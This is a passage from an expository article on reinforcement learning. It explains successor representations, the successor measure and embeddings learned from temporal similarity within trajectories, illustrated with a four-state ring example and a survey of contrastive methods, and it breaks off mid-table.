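# Successor representations and temporal similarity: when the order of states in a trajectory yields a useful embedding

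## States, trajectories and embeddings

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns from rewards how to act and must apply what it learned in one situation to similar ones. Raw sensor readings are a poor measure of that similarity. A robot's camera image changes in almost every pixel when someone switches off a lamp, but hardly at all when a small block moves from the table into a drawer. The successor representation instead describes each situation by the situations that tend to follow it. Dayan (1993) argued in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning* that how far an agent should generalise from one state to another depends on how similar their successors are, and that the representation should reflect this similarity.

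A related line of work starts from temporal similarity, a score for two observations that falls as the number of steps between them grows. A neural network then learns to give each observation a vector, so that the geometry of the vectors reproduces the scores. *World Modeling through Spectral Alignment* (Molin, Peng and colleagues, 2026) trains networks in this way on recordings of simulated robot arms. The temporal score needs only the order of the observations as supervision, with no object labels or measured distances.

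Both lines of work concern what an agent can learn about which states are alike when it knows only the order of its observations. Two states may be alike because one tends to follow soon after the other, or because both lead to the same places. These two kinds of similarity usually occur together, but two one-way doors into the same corridor lead to the same places even though nobody ever walks from one door to the other. Whether the two kinds agree depends on how the agent moves, which the theory describes using Markov chains.

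### From a policy to a Markov chain

A state is everything about the present situation that affects what happens next. An observation is what the agent's sensors receive, and it may contain less than the state. For example, a single camera frame shows where a ball is but not which way it is flying. Echchahed and Castro (2025), in *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish the two because most agents work from partial and possibly noisy inputs. Much of the theory assumes that each state produces exactly one observation, in which case "state" and "observation" are interchangeable.

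At every time step the agent takes an action. Its policy is the rule for choosing one, written π(a|x) for the probability of action a in state x. The environment then supplies the next state x′ with probability p(x′|x, a). Someone who watches only the states sees the combined effect of the two, which Seabrook and Wiskott (2025), in *What is the relation between Slow Feature Analysis and the Successor Representation?*, write as a sum over actions:

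P(x, x′) = Σₐ π(a|x) p(x′|x, a)

Without the actions, the process is a Markov chain, which moves among states with probabilities that depend only on the current state. The transition matrix P contains these probabilities. Each state has a row listing the probability of every possible next state, so each row sums to 1.

For example, four states, A, B, C and D, lie on a ring in that order, so A is next to B and D and opposite C. At each step, a walker stays put with probability 1/2 and moves to each neighbour with probability 1/4.

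| From | to A | to B | to C | to D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| B | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| D | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

Different combinations of policy and environment can produce this table. The walker may have three actions (stay, clockwise and anticlockwise) that always succeed, and choose them with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Or it may choose between clockwise and anticlockwise with equal probability on a slippery floor where half of all attempted moves fail. P is the same in both cases, so no record of states alone, however long, could distinguish them. An agent that learns only from the order of states can therefore learn only about P, which depends on both the environment and the walker's policy.

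Powers of the matrix give transition probabilities over multiple steps. The entry P²(x, x′) is the probability of being at x′ two steps after x. A walker that starts at A is back at A after two steps with probability 3/8, at B or D with probability 1/4 each, and at C, which it cannot reach in one step, with probability 1/8.

### What a trajectory shows

A trajectory is a recorded sequence of states, one per time step. A run of sixteen on the ring might read:

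A A B B C B B A D D D C D A A B

Suppose the letters are arbitrary names and the reader has never seen the ring. Repeated letters suggest that the walker often stays where it is, as it does in six of the fifteen steps. The other nine steps join A with B, B with C, C with D, and D with A, but never A with C or B with D. From this the reader can draw the ring correctly.

The reader could go wrong about frequency, however. C turns up only twice in sixteen, while A and B turn up five times each, which might suggest that C is a rare state. It is not. Over a long run the walker spends a quarter of its time in each of the four states. These long-run shares make up the stationary distribution μ, the set of probabilities that one more step of the chain leaves unchanged:

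μ(x′) = Σₓ μ(x) P(x, x′)

On the ring, μ is 1/4 for every state, because each column of the table also sums to 1. Most chains are less even. *A Tutorial on the Spectral Theory of Markov Chains* (Seabrook and Wiskott, 2022) gives the example of a doctoral student who switches between studying, seeing the professor, eating and drinking coffee. Solving the equation above with the tutorial's transition probabilities shows that the student spends about 53% of the time studying and about 5% with the professor. A state with a small share in μ appears rarely in a recording, so an agent has little data from which to learn about it.

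If the chain can get from any state to any other, it is called irreducible, and it has only one set of long-run shares, none of them zero. For the probabilities at a given time to settle down to those shares from any start, such a chain must also be aperiodic, which means that its possible return times to a state are not all multiples of some interval longer than one step. The ring meets both conditions, the second because the walker sometimes stays put. A walker that moved at every step would alternate between the pair A, C and the pair B, D. Molin and colleagues assume both conditions in their theory. The first fails when some changes are permanent, as when a cup breaks and stays broken.

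A chain is reversible if, in the long run, it passes from x to x′ as often as from x′ to x, that is, if μ(x)P(x, x′) = μ(x′)P(x′, x) for every pair of states. A recording of such a chain has the same statistics when played backwards. The ring is reversible. The probability of the sixteen-letter run above is the product of 1/4 for its start, 1/2 for each of its six stays and 1/4 for each of its nine moves, and it is the same when the run is read from right to left. The student's chain is not reversible, because it often goes from food to coffee but never directly back.

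The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, controls how far ahead an agent looks by shrinking the weight of each later step, so that an event k steps away counts γ^k as much as one happening now. With γ = 0.9, an event ten steps away has a weight of about 0.35. The return from time t is the discounted sum of rewards, r(t) + γ r(t+1) + γ² r(t+2) + ..., and the value of a state is the return an agent can expect from there under its policy. Discounting visits instead of rewards gives the successor matrix M, which contains the expected discounted number of visits from each state to every other.

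### Vectors for states

An embedding assigns each state or observation x a vector h(x) of d numbers. The function that computes this vector is called the encoder. It is usually a neural network, because there are too many possible inputs, such as camera images, to list in a table. The vectors are useful because they can be far shorter than the raw input and because they let a program calculate how similar two inputs are.

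The usual way to compare two embeddings is to take their inner product, which is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. For vectors of length 1, it equals the cosine of the angle between them, so it is 1 when they coincide, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The distance between two such vectors gives the same information, because its square is 2 minus twice the inner product. The inner product doesn't depend on the order of the vectors, whereas P(x, x′) and P(x′, x) can differ.

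The ring embeds naturally in the plane as the corners of a square: A at (1, 0), B at (0, 1), C at (−1, 0) and D at (0, −1). Each state has inner product 1 with itself, 0 with its two neighbours and −1 with the opposite state. Ranking the states by inner product gives the same order of closeness as the trajectory did, but someone who knew the layout chose these coordinates. In *Spectral Temporal Contrastive Learning*, Morin, Nath and colleagues (2023) study how a network can learn such coordinates from sequences alone, by treating observations close together in time as pairs to align. They learn one vector for each observation rather than one for a whole sequence.

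Some eigenvectors of P make good coordinates. Let f be a column that gives one number to each state, such as a reward or a coordinate. The entry of Pf for state x is the average of f one step after x. An eigenvector is a nonzero column that P only rescales, so that Pf = λf for some number λ, its eigenvalue. The column of ones is an eigenvector of every transition matrix, with eigenvalue 1, because averaging a constant changes nothing, but it is useless as a coordinate because it gives all states the same number. The horizontal coordinate of the square, (1, 0, −1, 0), is an eigenvector of the ring's P with eigenvalue 1/2. When an eigenvalue is positive and close to 1, the expected value of its eigenvector shrinks slowly as the chain runs, so states a few steps apart tend to get similar numbers. Such eigenvectors therefore suit an embedding meant to keep successive states close together.

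### What "useful" means

Morin and colleagues call a representation useful if a linear model can predict labels from it, even though the representation was trained without those labels. Others judge a representation by whether it leads to good decisions. Three uses matter here, and in all of them whatever works on top of the embedding should be simple. A large enough network could extract a robot's position from raw pixels without an embedding, so its success would not show that the embedding is useful.

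An agent can use the embedding to predict values. Instead of storing a separate number for every state, it stores one weight for each coordinate and takes the weighted sum, v(x) ≈ w₁h₁(x) + … + w_d h_d(x). Giorgi, Olivieri and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Connectivity on Laplacian Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, judge embeddings by the error of the best such sum, weighting each state's error by its share in the stationary distribution. (They measure rewards against their long-run average and do not discount them, but the form of the approximation is the same.) This should work well if value changes gradually along transitions, as one might hope, because the value of a state depends on the values of the states that follow. If the reward is at A on the ring, for example, A has the highest value, B and D tie, and C has the lowest, and the horizontal coordinate of the square puts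 the states in that order. If the reward moves to B, the vertical coordinate gives the new order. Only the weights change, so an agent that will face many tasks in one world can reuse the embedding.

An embedding may also let an observer recover physical quantities, such as the position of a block or the angle of a joint. The standard test is a linear probe, which freezes the embedding, fits a linear regression from its coordinates to the known quantity, and checks the predictions on observations held back from the fit. In one test case, Morin and colleagues use a larger version of the ring, made up of images of a teapot model turned to 400 different angles. Their probe predicts the cosine and sine of the angle because the angle itself jumps from 360 degrees to 0 between two images that look almost the same. On the four-state square, the cosine and sine are the two coordinates.

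The most demanding use is choosing actions to reach a goal. Molin and colleagues give the agent an image of the desired outcome and embed it. A second network, the predictor, estimates how the current embedding would change under a candidate sequence of actions. The planner samples many random sequences and scores each by the similarity between the predicted embedding and that of the goal. It then samples new sequences close to the best ones, and after a few rounds carries out the first part of the best sequence before planning again. This works only if higher similarity means real progress. Straight-line distance is a poor measure of progress when a wall stands between the robot and its goal, so *ChronoSRL* (2026) trains distances between embeddings to match the time an agent needs to get from one state to another. It also notes that distances that reflect time may not be enough for choosing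 actions. On the ring, the square shows that B is nearer to C than A is, but an agent at A still has to know which of its actions leads to B.

An embedding can pass one of these tests and fail another. If we shrink the vertical coordinate of the square to a hundredth of its size, a linear probe does just as well as before, at least without noise, because the regression can multiply that coordinate by a hundred. But a planner that scores states by their plain distance to a goal at B would now score D, on the far side of the ring, almost as well as B itself.

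## The successor representation and the successor measure

Dayan's 1993 proposal grew out of temporal difference learning, which estimates the value of a state from the estimated value of the next state. When a program computes values as weighted sums of features, correcting the value of one state also shifts the value of every state with similar features, so states should have similar features only if they have similar successors. Dayan used temporal difference learning to learn the features as well as the values, with the features of a state being its row in the successor matrix M, and illustrated the result on a navigation task. An earlier paper, Dayan's *Navigating through Temporal Difference*, had already found that a self-supervised hidden representation improved performance on a grid task.

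### Counting discounted visits

The entry M(x, x′) is the expected number of visits to x′ by a walker that starts at x, where a visit after k steps counts γ^k. Since P^k(x, x′) is the probability of being at x′ after k steps,

M = I + γP + γ²P² + γ³P³ + …

The identity matrix I accounts for step 0, when the walker is at x. Each row of P^k sums to 1, so each row of M sums to 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), which is 5 when γ = 0.8. Changing the policy can change how these 5 discounted visits are divided among the states, but not their total.

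There is no need to add up the infinite series. Every term after the first contains a factor γP, and taking it out on the left leaves the whole series behind it:

M = I + γP(I + γP + γ²P² + …) = I + γPM

The forward Bellman equation is M = I + γPM. Moving γPM to the other side gives (I − γP)M = I, so M = (I − γP)⁻¹. Factoring γP out of the series M = Σₜ₌₀^∞ γᵗPᵗ on the right, rather than on the left, gives the backward Bellman equation, M = I + γMP.

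*Learning Successor States and Goal-Dependent Values* (Blier, Tallec and Ollivier, 2021) explains the difference between the forward and backward equations in terms of paths. M(x, x′) is the sum over all paths from x to x′, each weighted by its probability and by γ to the power of its length. The forward equation extends paths by adding a transition at the start, and the backward equation adds one at the end. Ordinary value functions satisfy only the forward equation, because they depend on a starting state but not on a particular destination.

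On the ring from the previous section, symmetry leaves three unknowns: s for a state with itself, n for a neighbour and o for the opposite state. With γ = 0.8 the forward equation becomes

s = 1 + 0.8(s/2 + n/2)
n = 0.8(n/2 + s/4 + o/4)
o = 0.8(o/2 + n/2)

and the solution is s = 7/3, n = 1 and o = 2/3.

| M | to A | to B | to C | to D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| from A | 7/3 | 1 | 2/3 | 1 |
| from B | 1 | 7/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
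| from C | 2/3 | 1 | 7/3 | 1 |
| from D | 1 | 2/3 | 1 | 7/3 |

P has a zero for A and C, since no single step joins them. M has 2/3, because the walker gets there eventually.

### From rewards to values

Let R be the column of rewards, one for each state. The expected reward k steps ahead is P^kR, so the column of values is V = R + γPR + γ²P²R + … = MR. Suppose the walker earns 3 at every step it spends at C and pays 1 at every step it spends at B. Then R = (0, −1, 3, 0), and the value of A is

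7/3 × 0 + 1 × (−1) + 2/3 × 3 + 1 × 0 = 1

The same sum gives 2/3 for B, 6 for C and 7/3 for D. B and D are equally close to C, but B has a lower value because its reward is negative and the walker often stays there. If the reward of 3 moves from C to D, the same M gives new values of 2, −1/3, 2 and 19/3 for A, B, C and D.

*Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) places M between two older approaches. An agent with a full model of its world can work out the values for any reward, but only by simulating or iterating. An agent that stores values directly can act at once, but has to relearn them when the reward changes. With M, an agent can compute the values for a new reward with one matrix multiplication.

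A change in the world requires more relearning than a change in reward. Suppose a wall is placed between C and D, and a walker that tries to cross it stays where it is. A's own transitions don't change, but all four entries in A's row of M do, from (2.33, 1, 0.67, 1) to about (2.38, 0.95, 0.48, 1.19). A change of policy also makes M out of date. In a maze example from Carvalho and colleagues, the entry from the agent's position to one state on the way to the goal is 0.16 under a random policy and 0.66 under the optimal one. So when the reward changes, V = MR gives the values of the old policy under the new reward. Carvalho and colleagues consider these a good first guess at the values the agent will have once its policy adapts.

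### Continuous states

A robot's joint can take any angle within a range. If its motor is even slightly noisy, the probability that it ever returns to exactly 31.7 degrees is zero, and a table of visits to exact angles would be empty after step 0. The joint does spend time between 31 and 32 degrees, however. The successor measure therefore assigns expected discounted visits to regions X instead of single states:

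M(x, X) = Σₖ γ^k P^k(x, X)

Here P^k(x, X) is the probability of being in X after k steps from x. Blier and colleagues prove that this M still inverts I − γP, turns rewards into values, and totals 1/(1 − γ) over the whole space.

A neural network can't list every region, so it learns a density instead, which compares the expected visits near x′ with how common such states are in the data. When the data come from a long run of the policy, this is the successor density M(x, x′)/μ(x′). On the ring, where μ is 1/4 everywhere, dividing by μ just multiplies M by 4. It matters more in the previous section's example of the doctoral student. As γ approaches 1, expected visits to studying and to seeing the professor come to differ by a factor of about ten from any starting state. Dividing by μ removes this factor, which reflects how common the two states are and not which is closer.

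The obvious way to learn the density is to draw a state and a target independently from the data and give a reward when they match. With N equally common states, they match with probability 1/N, and the density formula sets the reward for a match to N. The reward therefore has mean 1 and variance N − 1. With ten thousand states, the reward is almost always zero and very occasionally ten thousand. In a continuous space, the state and target never match, and the variance is infinite.

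Blier and colleagues avoid the lottery by noticing that an agent always reaches some target, namely the state it is in. They treat the certain visit at step 0 as known and have the network learn only the density m of the later visits. Each update uses a recorded transition from x to x′ and a state z drawn independently from the data, and changes the network's parameters in proportion to

γ ∂m(x, x′) + ∂m(x, z) [γ m(x′, z) − m(x, z)]

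where ∂m is the gradient of m with respect to the parameters. The first term raises the density at the state that actually came next. The second moves m(x, z) towards γm(x′, z), as the forward Bellman equation requires. Nobody has to know how common each state is. The density divides by that frequency, and drawing z from the data multiplies by it again, so the two cancel. If m is smooth and bounded, the update has finite variance, and on average it equals the one the lottery would have given.

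Finite variance does not guarantee convergence. Blier and colleagues carry over three known convergence results from temporal difference learning. Learning converges for a table if the learner keeps visiting every pair of states, and for a weighted sum of fixed features if states are drawn from the stationary distribution. For an arbitrary smooth model, such as a neural network, the result also requires a reversible chain and guarantees only a local minimum of the error. The density can also be written as an inner product between one vector for x and another for x′, which connects the successor measure to embeddings.

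### Learning M from trajectories

Monte Carlo estimation follows the definition. Choose a moment when the walker was at x, go through the rest of the recording, and add γ^k for every visit to x′ that came k steps later. In the sixteen-letter run on the ring,

A A B B C B B A D D D C D A A B

C comes 4 and 11 steps after the first A, which gives 0.8⁴ + 0.8¹¹, or about 0.50, as one estimate of M(A, C). The last two As each give an estimate of zero, because the recording stops before the walker returns to C. The average over all five As is 0.30, while the true value is 0.67.

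Temporal difference learning needs only single transitions. After a step from x to y, it adjusts the whole row for x, one entry for each target x′:

M(x, x′) ← M(x, x′) + η [1(x = x′) + γM(y, x′) − M(x, x′)]

Here η is the learning rate and 1(x = x′) is 1 if the two states are the same and 0 otherwise. The update uses the current estimate for y in place of the future that actually followed, which is called bootstrapping. Bootstrapping passes information back one step at a time, so a learner that starts with M = 0 and goes through the sixteen letters once still has M(A, C) = 0 at the end, because at each step out of A the next state had no estimate for C yet. If the learner replays the same fifteen transitions many times with a shrinking learning rate, M(A, C) settles at 0.47. Counting the transitions to estimate P and then inverting I − γP gives the same number. This is closer to the true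 value than 0.30, mainly because bootstrapping doesn't treat the end of the recording as the end of the walk.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the usual account for values, in which Monte Carlo estimates are unbiased but vary a lot because they add up all the randomness along a trajectory. Bootstrapped targets vary less because each depends on one random transition, but they carry over the errors of the current estimate. TD(λ) is a family of methods that lets the user choose a point between the two.

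Zheng, Salakhutdinov and Eysenbach (2023), in *Contrastive Difference Predictive Coding*, measured how much this matters for discounted visits using contrastive learning, which raises the similarity of chosen pairs and lowers that of randomly drawn ones. Their Monte Carlo version pairs a state and action with a state from later in the same trajectory. The bootstrapped version pairs them with the next state and uses the model's own predictions for everything after it. In a small gridworld, the bootstrapped version needed about 6,500 transitions to match what the Monte Carlo version achieved with 10 million. It also matched Dayan's tabular method with roughly a twentieth of the data. Since the tabular method also bootstraps, bootstrapping can't be the whole explanation for this efficiency.

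Zheng and colleagues also found that only the bootstrapped version could "stitch", or join pieces of different trajectories to find a route between two places that never occurred in the same one. A Monte Carlo count uses only the states within a single trajectory, but a neural network generalises between similar states whatever its training targets are. Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025), in *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, found that Monte Carlo methods with function approximation can stitch as well, and suggest that bootstrapping may bring diminishing returns as models grow. Bootstrapping can still help in robotics. *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) compared bootstrapped and Monte Carlo predictions of whether a robot will complete its task, and the bootstrapped ones followed the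 progress of the task more consistently. The predictions were of a probability of success rather than M, but the same argument about variance applies.

Blier and colleagues show that when M is stored as a table and the rewards are fixed and known, learning M by temporal differences and multiplying by R gives exactly the same values as ordinary temporal difference learning. Learning M has an advantage when the reward arrives late or changes, or when a network can generalise across targets. Blier and colleagues also derive a faster update, M ← 2M − M² + γMPM, which joins two known paths with a transition and so roughly doubles the length of the paths it covers, whereas the other updates add a single step. This update is more sensitive to sampling noise, and its neural network version is numerically unstable.

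### Quantities that resemble M

The hitting time is the number of steps T until the walker first reaches a state. On the ring it averages 6 steps to a neighbour and 8 to the opposite state. M counts every visit, including those after the first, so

M(x, x′) = E[γ^T] × M(x′, x′)

where E[γ^T] is the average discount at first arrival. On the ring this is 3/7 for a neighbour and 2/7 for the opposite state. Now imagine a doorway and an armchair that take equally long to reach. The armchair gets the larger entry in M, because people stay in it. That is right for a reward that pays at every step and wrong for a biscuit that someone can eat only once. *A First-occupancy Representation For Reinforcement Learning* proposes an alternative to M for such cases, based on first arrivals.

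Successor features replace visits to states with discounted totals of chosen features, such as whether food is in view. If Φ is the table of features for each state, the successor features are MΦ. Carvalho and colleagues point out that MΦ equals M when every state has its own indicator feature. Using fewer features makes the table smaller but loses information. If the only feature on the ring is 1 at A and B and 0 at C and D, then A and B both get 10/3 and C and D both get 5/3. We cannot recover any reward that differs between A and B from these values.

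The optimal goal-reaching value resembles a column of M, but each goal has its own policy. If the walker's actions on the ring always succeed and it earns a reward of 1 for every step at its goal, the best policy for goal C is to go there and stay. This is worth 5 from C, 4 from B or D, and 3.2 from A. From any state, the optimal values of the four goals total 16.2, while a single policy's discounted visits total 5. Optimal values also don't add across goals. From A, the goals B and D are worth 4 each, but a walker rewarded at both still earns at most 4 because it can't stay in two places. The corresponding entries of M add exactly, 1 + 1 = 2, because both describe the same walk. Blier and colleagues show that the optimal values can have an infinite total in continuous spaces, and that they have no backward Bellman equation.

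The default representation weights paths by reward as well as by probability. Esterhuysen and Jonsson (2026), in *The Terminal Representation in Reinforcement Learning*, write it in a form equivalent to Z = (I − WP)⁻¹W, where W is a diagonal matrix with the entry exp(r(x)/λ) for a state with reward r(x), and λ is a positive constant. Each state on a path multiplies the path's weight by its own factor, so paths through low-reward states get little weight. If every state had the same reward and this factor were γ, Z would be γM. The setting has terminal states, where an episode ends, and penalises the agent for departing from a default policy. Given Z, the agent can compute optimal values for any rewards at the terminal states, whereas M gives only the values of a fixed policy. However, Z becomes out of date when the rewards at non-terminal states change. Esterhuysen and Jonsson's own terminal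 representation keeps only the weighted paths that end in a terminal state, with one column per terminal state, so it is a smaller table.

### Two conventions

Papers disagree about whether the present counts as a visit, and about whether to multiply M by 1 − γ. Blier and colleagues and Seabrook and Wiskott count from step 0 and leave the sum as it is. Carvalho and colleagues count from step 1, using P + γP² + γ²P³ + …, which equals (M − I)/γ. Bagatella, Rupf and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities*, count from step 0 and multiply by 1 − γ, while Zheng and colleagues count from step 1 and multiply. For the ring with γ = 0.8, the same walk then produces four sets of numbers:

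| Convention | Itself | Each neighbour | Opposite | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From step 0 | 7/3 | 1 | 2/3 | 5 |
| From step 1 | 5/3 | 5/4 | 5/6 | 5 |
| From step 0, times 1 − γ | 7/15 | 1/5 | 2/15 | 1 |
| From step 1, times 1 − γ | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 1 |

Multiplying by 1 − γ only rescales each row, making it a probability distribution. This is the distribution of the walker's final position if the walk ends with probability 1 − γ after every counted step.

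Whether counting starts at step 0 or step 1 can matter more. Consider a walker on the ring that moves at every step. From either A or C, it moves to B or D with equal probability. If we count visits from step 1, A and C have identical rows and therefore the same representation, although the walker can never get from one to the other in a single step. If we count from step 0, the rows differ because they include the visit to the starting state. A walk from A then makes 17/9 expected discounted visits to A and 8/9 to C.

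## Similarity measured by time steps within a trajectory

Temporal similarity is defined on a single recorded trajectory, whereas the successor matrix averages over every trajectory an agent might take. The similarity between the observations at time indices i and j depends only on |i − j| and decreases as |i − j| grows, as in γ^|i−j|. It is undefined for observations from different trajectories.

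The score belongs to two moments and not to two states. In the sixteen-letter run on the ring,

A A B B C B B A D D D C D A A B

the last C comes 2 steps before an A, which gives a score of 0.64 with γ = 0.8. But 11 steps separate the same C from the first A, which gives 0.09. An encoder that assigns one vector to each state can give A and C only one inner product, so training has to settle on a compromise between such scores.

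### Order, gap and direction

The order of a recording is the sequence in which its observations occurred. The gap between two observations is the number of time steps between them. A score has direction if its value from x to y can differ from its value from y to x.

Dropping frames separates order from gap. If we keep only every other letter of the run above, it becomes

A B C B D D D A

The remaining letters are still in the right order, but the gaps between them have halved. B is now next to D, so a map drawn from neighbouring letters would join two opposite corners of the ring. The recording is now effectively from a chain with transition matrix P², which allows that move. Squaring the discount preserves the score γ^|i−j| under this regular thinning, since a discount of 0.8 per old step is equivalent to 0.64 per new step. If a camera loses frames at random, no single discount can restore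 the original scores.

Few methods use order alone, but *Shuffle and Learn* (Misra, Zitnick and Hebert, 2016) comes close. It takes three frames from a video of a person moving and trains a network to predict whether the middle frame came between the other two in the video. A reversed sequence also counts as correct, because two frames of a hand and a coffee cup could show someone picking the cup up or putting it down. The labels therefore don't indicate the direction of time or the number of time steps between frames. The size of the gaps still affected the results, however, through the choice of frames. Raising the maximum distance between the outer frames from 30 to 60 increased accuracy from 60.2% to 72.1% on the ordering task and from 47.2% to 50.9% on a later action-recognition task. Taking the wrong middle frames from at least 60 frames away instead of 15 lowered the two figures to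 64.3% and 49.1%.

*R3M* (Nair, Rajeswaran and colleagues, 2022) also takes three frames in order, from videos of people doing everyday tasks, and trains the embedding of the first to lie closer to that of the second than to that of the third. The loss depends on which frame is nearer in time but not on how much nearer. *Investigating Pre-Training Objectives for Generalization in Vision-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found this loss hard to train with and replaced it with a version that fixes the time gaps, so that the second and third frames always come 3 and 6 steps after the first.

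The step count |i − j| is meaningful only if the steps are about equally long, although Molin and colleagues describe their temporal score as requiring only the ordering of observations. Equal step length is a safe assumption for a simulator that saves frames at regular intervals, but a poor one for robot recordings collected from many laboratories. The recordings used for *RoboJEPA* (2026), a model of how robots' surroundings respond to their actions, run at 1 to 60 frames per second. Its loader drops frames to bring them towards a common rate of 5 per second, but it cannot add frames. By the loader's formula, a recording made at one frame per second keeps all its frames, so its steps remain five times the target length.

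Another remedy is to tell the model how long each step lasts. Nhu, Son and Lin (2025) argue in *Time-Aware World Model for Adaptive Prediction and Control* that models trained with one fixed step length often do badly when observations arrive at a different rate. Their model takes the step length as an input and is trained on a mixture of lengths, which improved control across observation rates without extra training data. Their encoder doesn't receive the step length because it only turns an observation into a vector. Temporal similarity uses the gaps between states to train the encoder, so the correction would have to go into the similarity score, for example by replacing |i − j| with elapsed seconds.

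### From gaps to training pairs

The simplest way to learn similarity from time steps is to choose a window and treat any two observations inside it as a positive pair, whose embeddings training should make more similar. Morin and colleagues use a window of one step, as does the basic method in *The Laplacian in RL* (Wu, Tucker and Nachum, 2018). On the ring, this makes A and B a positive pair but never A and C. Wu and colleagues define the affinity of two states as the average of the transition densities in both directions, to remove direction. They also report that pairs several steps apart worked better in their reinforcement learning experiments.

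*MOOSS* (2024) assigns pairs of states to levels of similarity based on the number of time steps between them, rather than treating all pairs within a window alike. Pairs at each distance up to a limit should be more similar than pairs farther apart, and all pairs beyond the limit share the lowest level.

A smoother option is to draw the gap at random. *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (Mohamed, Ji and colleagues, 2026) pairs a state and action with the state Δ steps later, where the gap Δ has probability (1 − γ)γ^Δ. With γ = 0.8, a gap of 0 has probability 0.2, a gap of 1 has probability 0.16, and longer gaps are progressively rarer. The average gap is 4.

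The inner product of two vectors from the same encoder is symmetric, so it does not show which state came first, even if each state is paired only with later ones. Mohamed and colleagues use one encoder for the present state and action and another for the future state, so swapping the roles can change the score. *Inference via Interpolation* (2024) also uses two encoders, and its analysis covers both pairs with random discounted gaps and pairs that are always k steps apart.

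*Contrastive Abstraction for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares four distributions for choosing the time of the second state in a training pair. A uniform distribution over the trajectory ignores closeness in time. Gaussian and Laplace distributions favour nearby states in both the past and the future, while an exponential distribution covers only future states. The Laplace distribution has the same shape as the temporal kernel γ^|i−j| because its probability falls by a constant factor with each further step. When pairs are sampled this way, the factor determines how often a pair appears in training. With a graded target, the inner product of the two embeddings is instead trained to match γ^|i−j|.

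Positive pairs can be far apart in time. *VIP* (2022) learns from videos of someone reaching a goal. In its loss, the positive example for the goal frame is the first frame of the video, which is the farthest from it in time, and the negatives come from the middle. The loss also requires the estimated values of successive frames to be consistent, as in temporal difference learning. This consistency spreads out the frames, so those farther from the goal in time end up farther from it in the embedding.

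| Method | Signal | Depends on gaps | Score has direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misra and colleagues | Which of three frames lies between the others | Only through sampling | No |
| Nair and colleagues | Which of two later frames is nearer | Only through sampling | No |
| Morin and colleagues | Successive states | Yes | No |
| Mohamed and colleagues | A future state at a random gap | Yes | Yes |
| Molin and colleagues | The target γ^\|i−j\| | Yes | No |

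### Why attraction is not enough

Suppose training only pulls positive pairs together, by minimising the average squared distance between the embeddings of successive states. The easiest solution, called collapse, is to give every state the same vector. All the distances are then zero, but the embedding is useless.

Negative pairs are the usual protection. The loss of Morin and colleagues is

L = −2 E[h(x)·h(x′)] + E[(h(x)·h(y))²]

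where x′ is the state after x, and x and y are independent draws from the stationary distribution. The first term rewards similarity between successive states. The second penalises any inner product other than zero between randomly drawn ones. Without it, the loss would keep falling as all the states shared an ever longer vector.

On the ring, one shared vector of length 1 makes every inner product 1, so the loss is −2 + 1 = −1, and no other length does better. Now keep a constant first coordinate and add the two coordinates of the square:

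A = (1, 1, 0), B = (1, 0, 1), C = (1, −1, 0), D = (1, 0, −1)

The inner product is 2 for a state with itself, 1 for neighbours and 0 for opposite states. The walker stays put half the time, so successive states have an average inner product of 1.5. The average squared inner product over random pairs is (4 + 1 + 0 + 1)/4, also 1.5. The loss is therefore −3 + 1.5 = −1.5, which is lower than the collapsed solution's. Negative pairs prevent collapse here only because the embedding has more than one coordinate. With just one, the constant would still be the best choice.

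The randomly drawn pairs can be close together. Two independent draws on the ring give the same state or two neighbours three times out of four. Training still works because its net effect is to pull together states that follow one another more often than they would by chance.

Many contrastive methods use a different loss, InfoNCE, which turns the task into a multiple-choice question. Given x, one positive x⁺ and N negatives, the loss is

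−log [exp s(x, x⁺) / (exp s(x, x⁺) + Σ exp s(x, x⁻))]

where s is the similarity of two embeddings and the sum runs over the negatives. A collapsed embedding gives all N + 1 candidates the same score, so it does no better than guessing. The choice of negatives matters, as Echchahed and Castro explain. If they are too easy to tell from the positive, learning stalls, and if they are too hard, they can obstruct it.

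Collapse can also be prevented by a constraint on the whole set of embeddings. Slow feature analysis, which Seabrook and Wiskott relate to the successor representation, finds outputs that change as slowly as possible over time. Each output must have mean 0 and variance 1 and be uncorrelated with the others, which excludes constants. Wu and colleagues require coordinates that are orthonormal under the stationary distribution, then relax this into a penalty on independently drawn states u and v:

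(h(u)·h(v))² − |h(u)|² − |h(v)|² + d

This penalty pushes the embeddings of random states away from zero and towards right angles with each other, so a constraint on coordinates can be equivalent to a repulsion between random states.

*LeWorldModel* (2026) prevents collapse without negatives by pushing the distribution of embeddings towards a Gaussian with equal spread in all directions. This works less well when simple environments have too little variety to fill a high-dimensional Gaussian. Molin and colleagues object more generally that embeddings can be well spread out and still omit what matters, for example by separating the postures of a robot arm while leaving out the objects it has to move. They therefore specify which observations should be similar, and by how much.

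### How SpecWM learns from time gaps

Molin and colleagues' proposed model, SpecWM, trains on 24 clips of 23 frames in each update. Neighbouring frames are 5 simulator steps apart in two of its three test environments and 10 in the third.

For every two frames in a clip, the training program takes the gap |i − j| and converts it to a target:

K(i, j) = exp(−|i − j|/σ)

The bandwidth σ is the median gap over the pairs that have a target, and it sets how quickly similarity fades. For a 23-frame clip, σ is 7, so neighbouring frames have a similarity of γ = exp(−1/7), or about 0.87. Frames 7 steps apart have a similarity of 0.37, and the first and last frames 0.04. Because σ depends on the number of frames rather than on seconds, a 23-frame clip sampled half as often would have the same similarities, but each would apply to an interval twice as long.

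All the scores are positive, so a network could reduce much of its error by matching their average level. Double centring removes this shared level. It subtracts the mean of the row and the mean of the column from each entry and adds back the mean of the whole matrix. For a clip of three frames with γ = 1/2, the matrix changes as follows:

| | Before: 1 | 2 | 3 | After: 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
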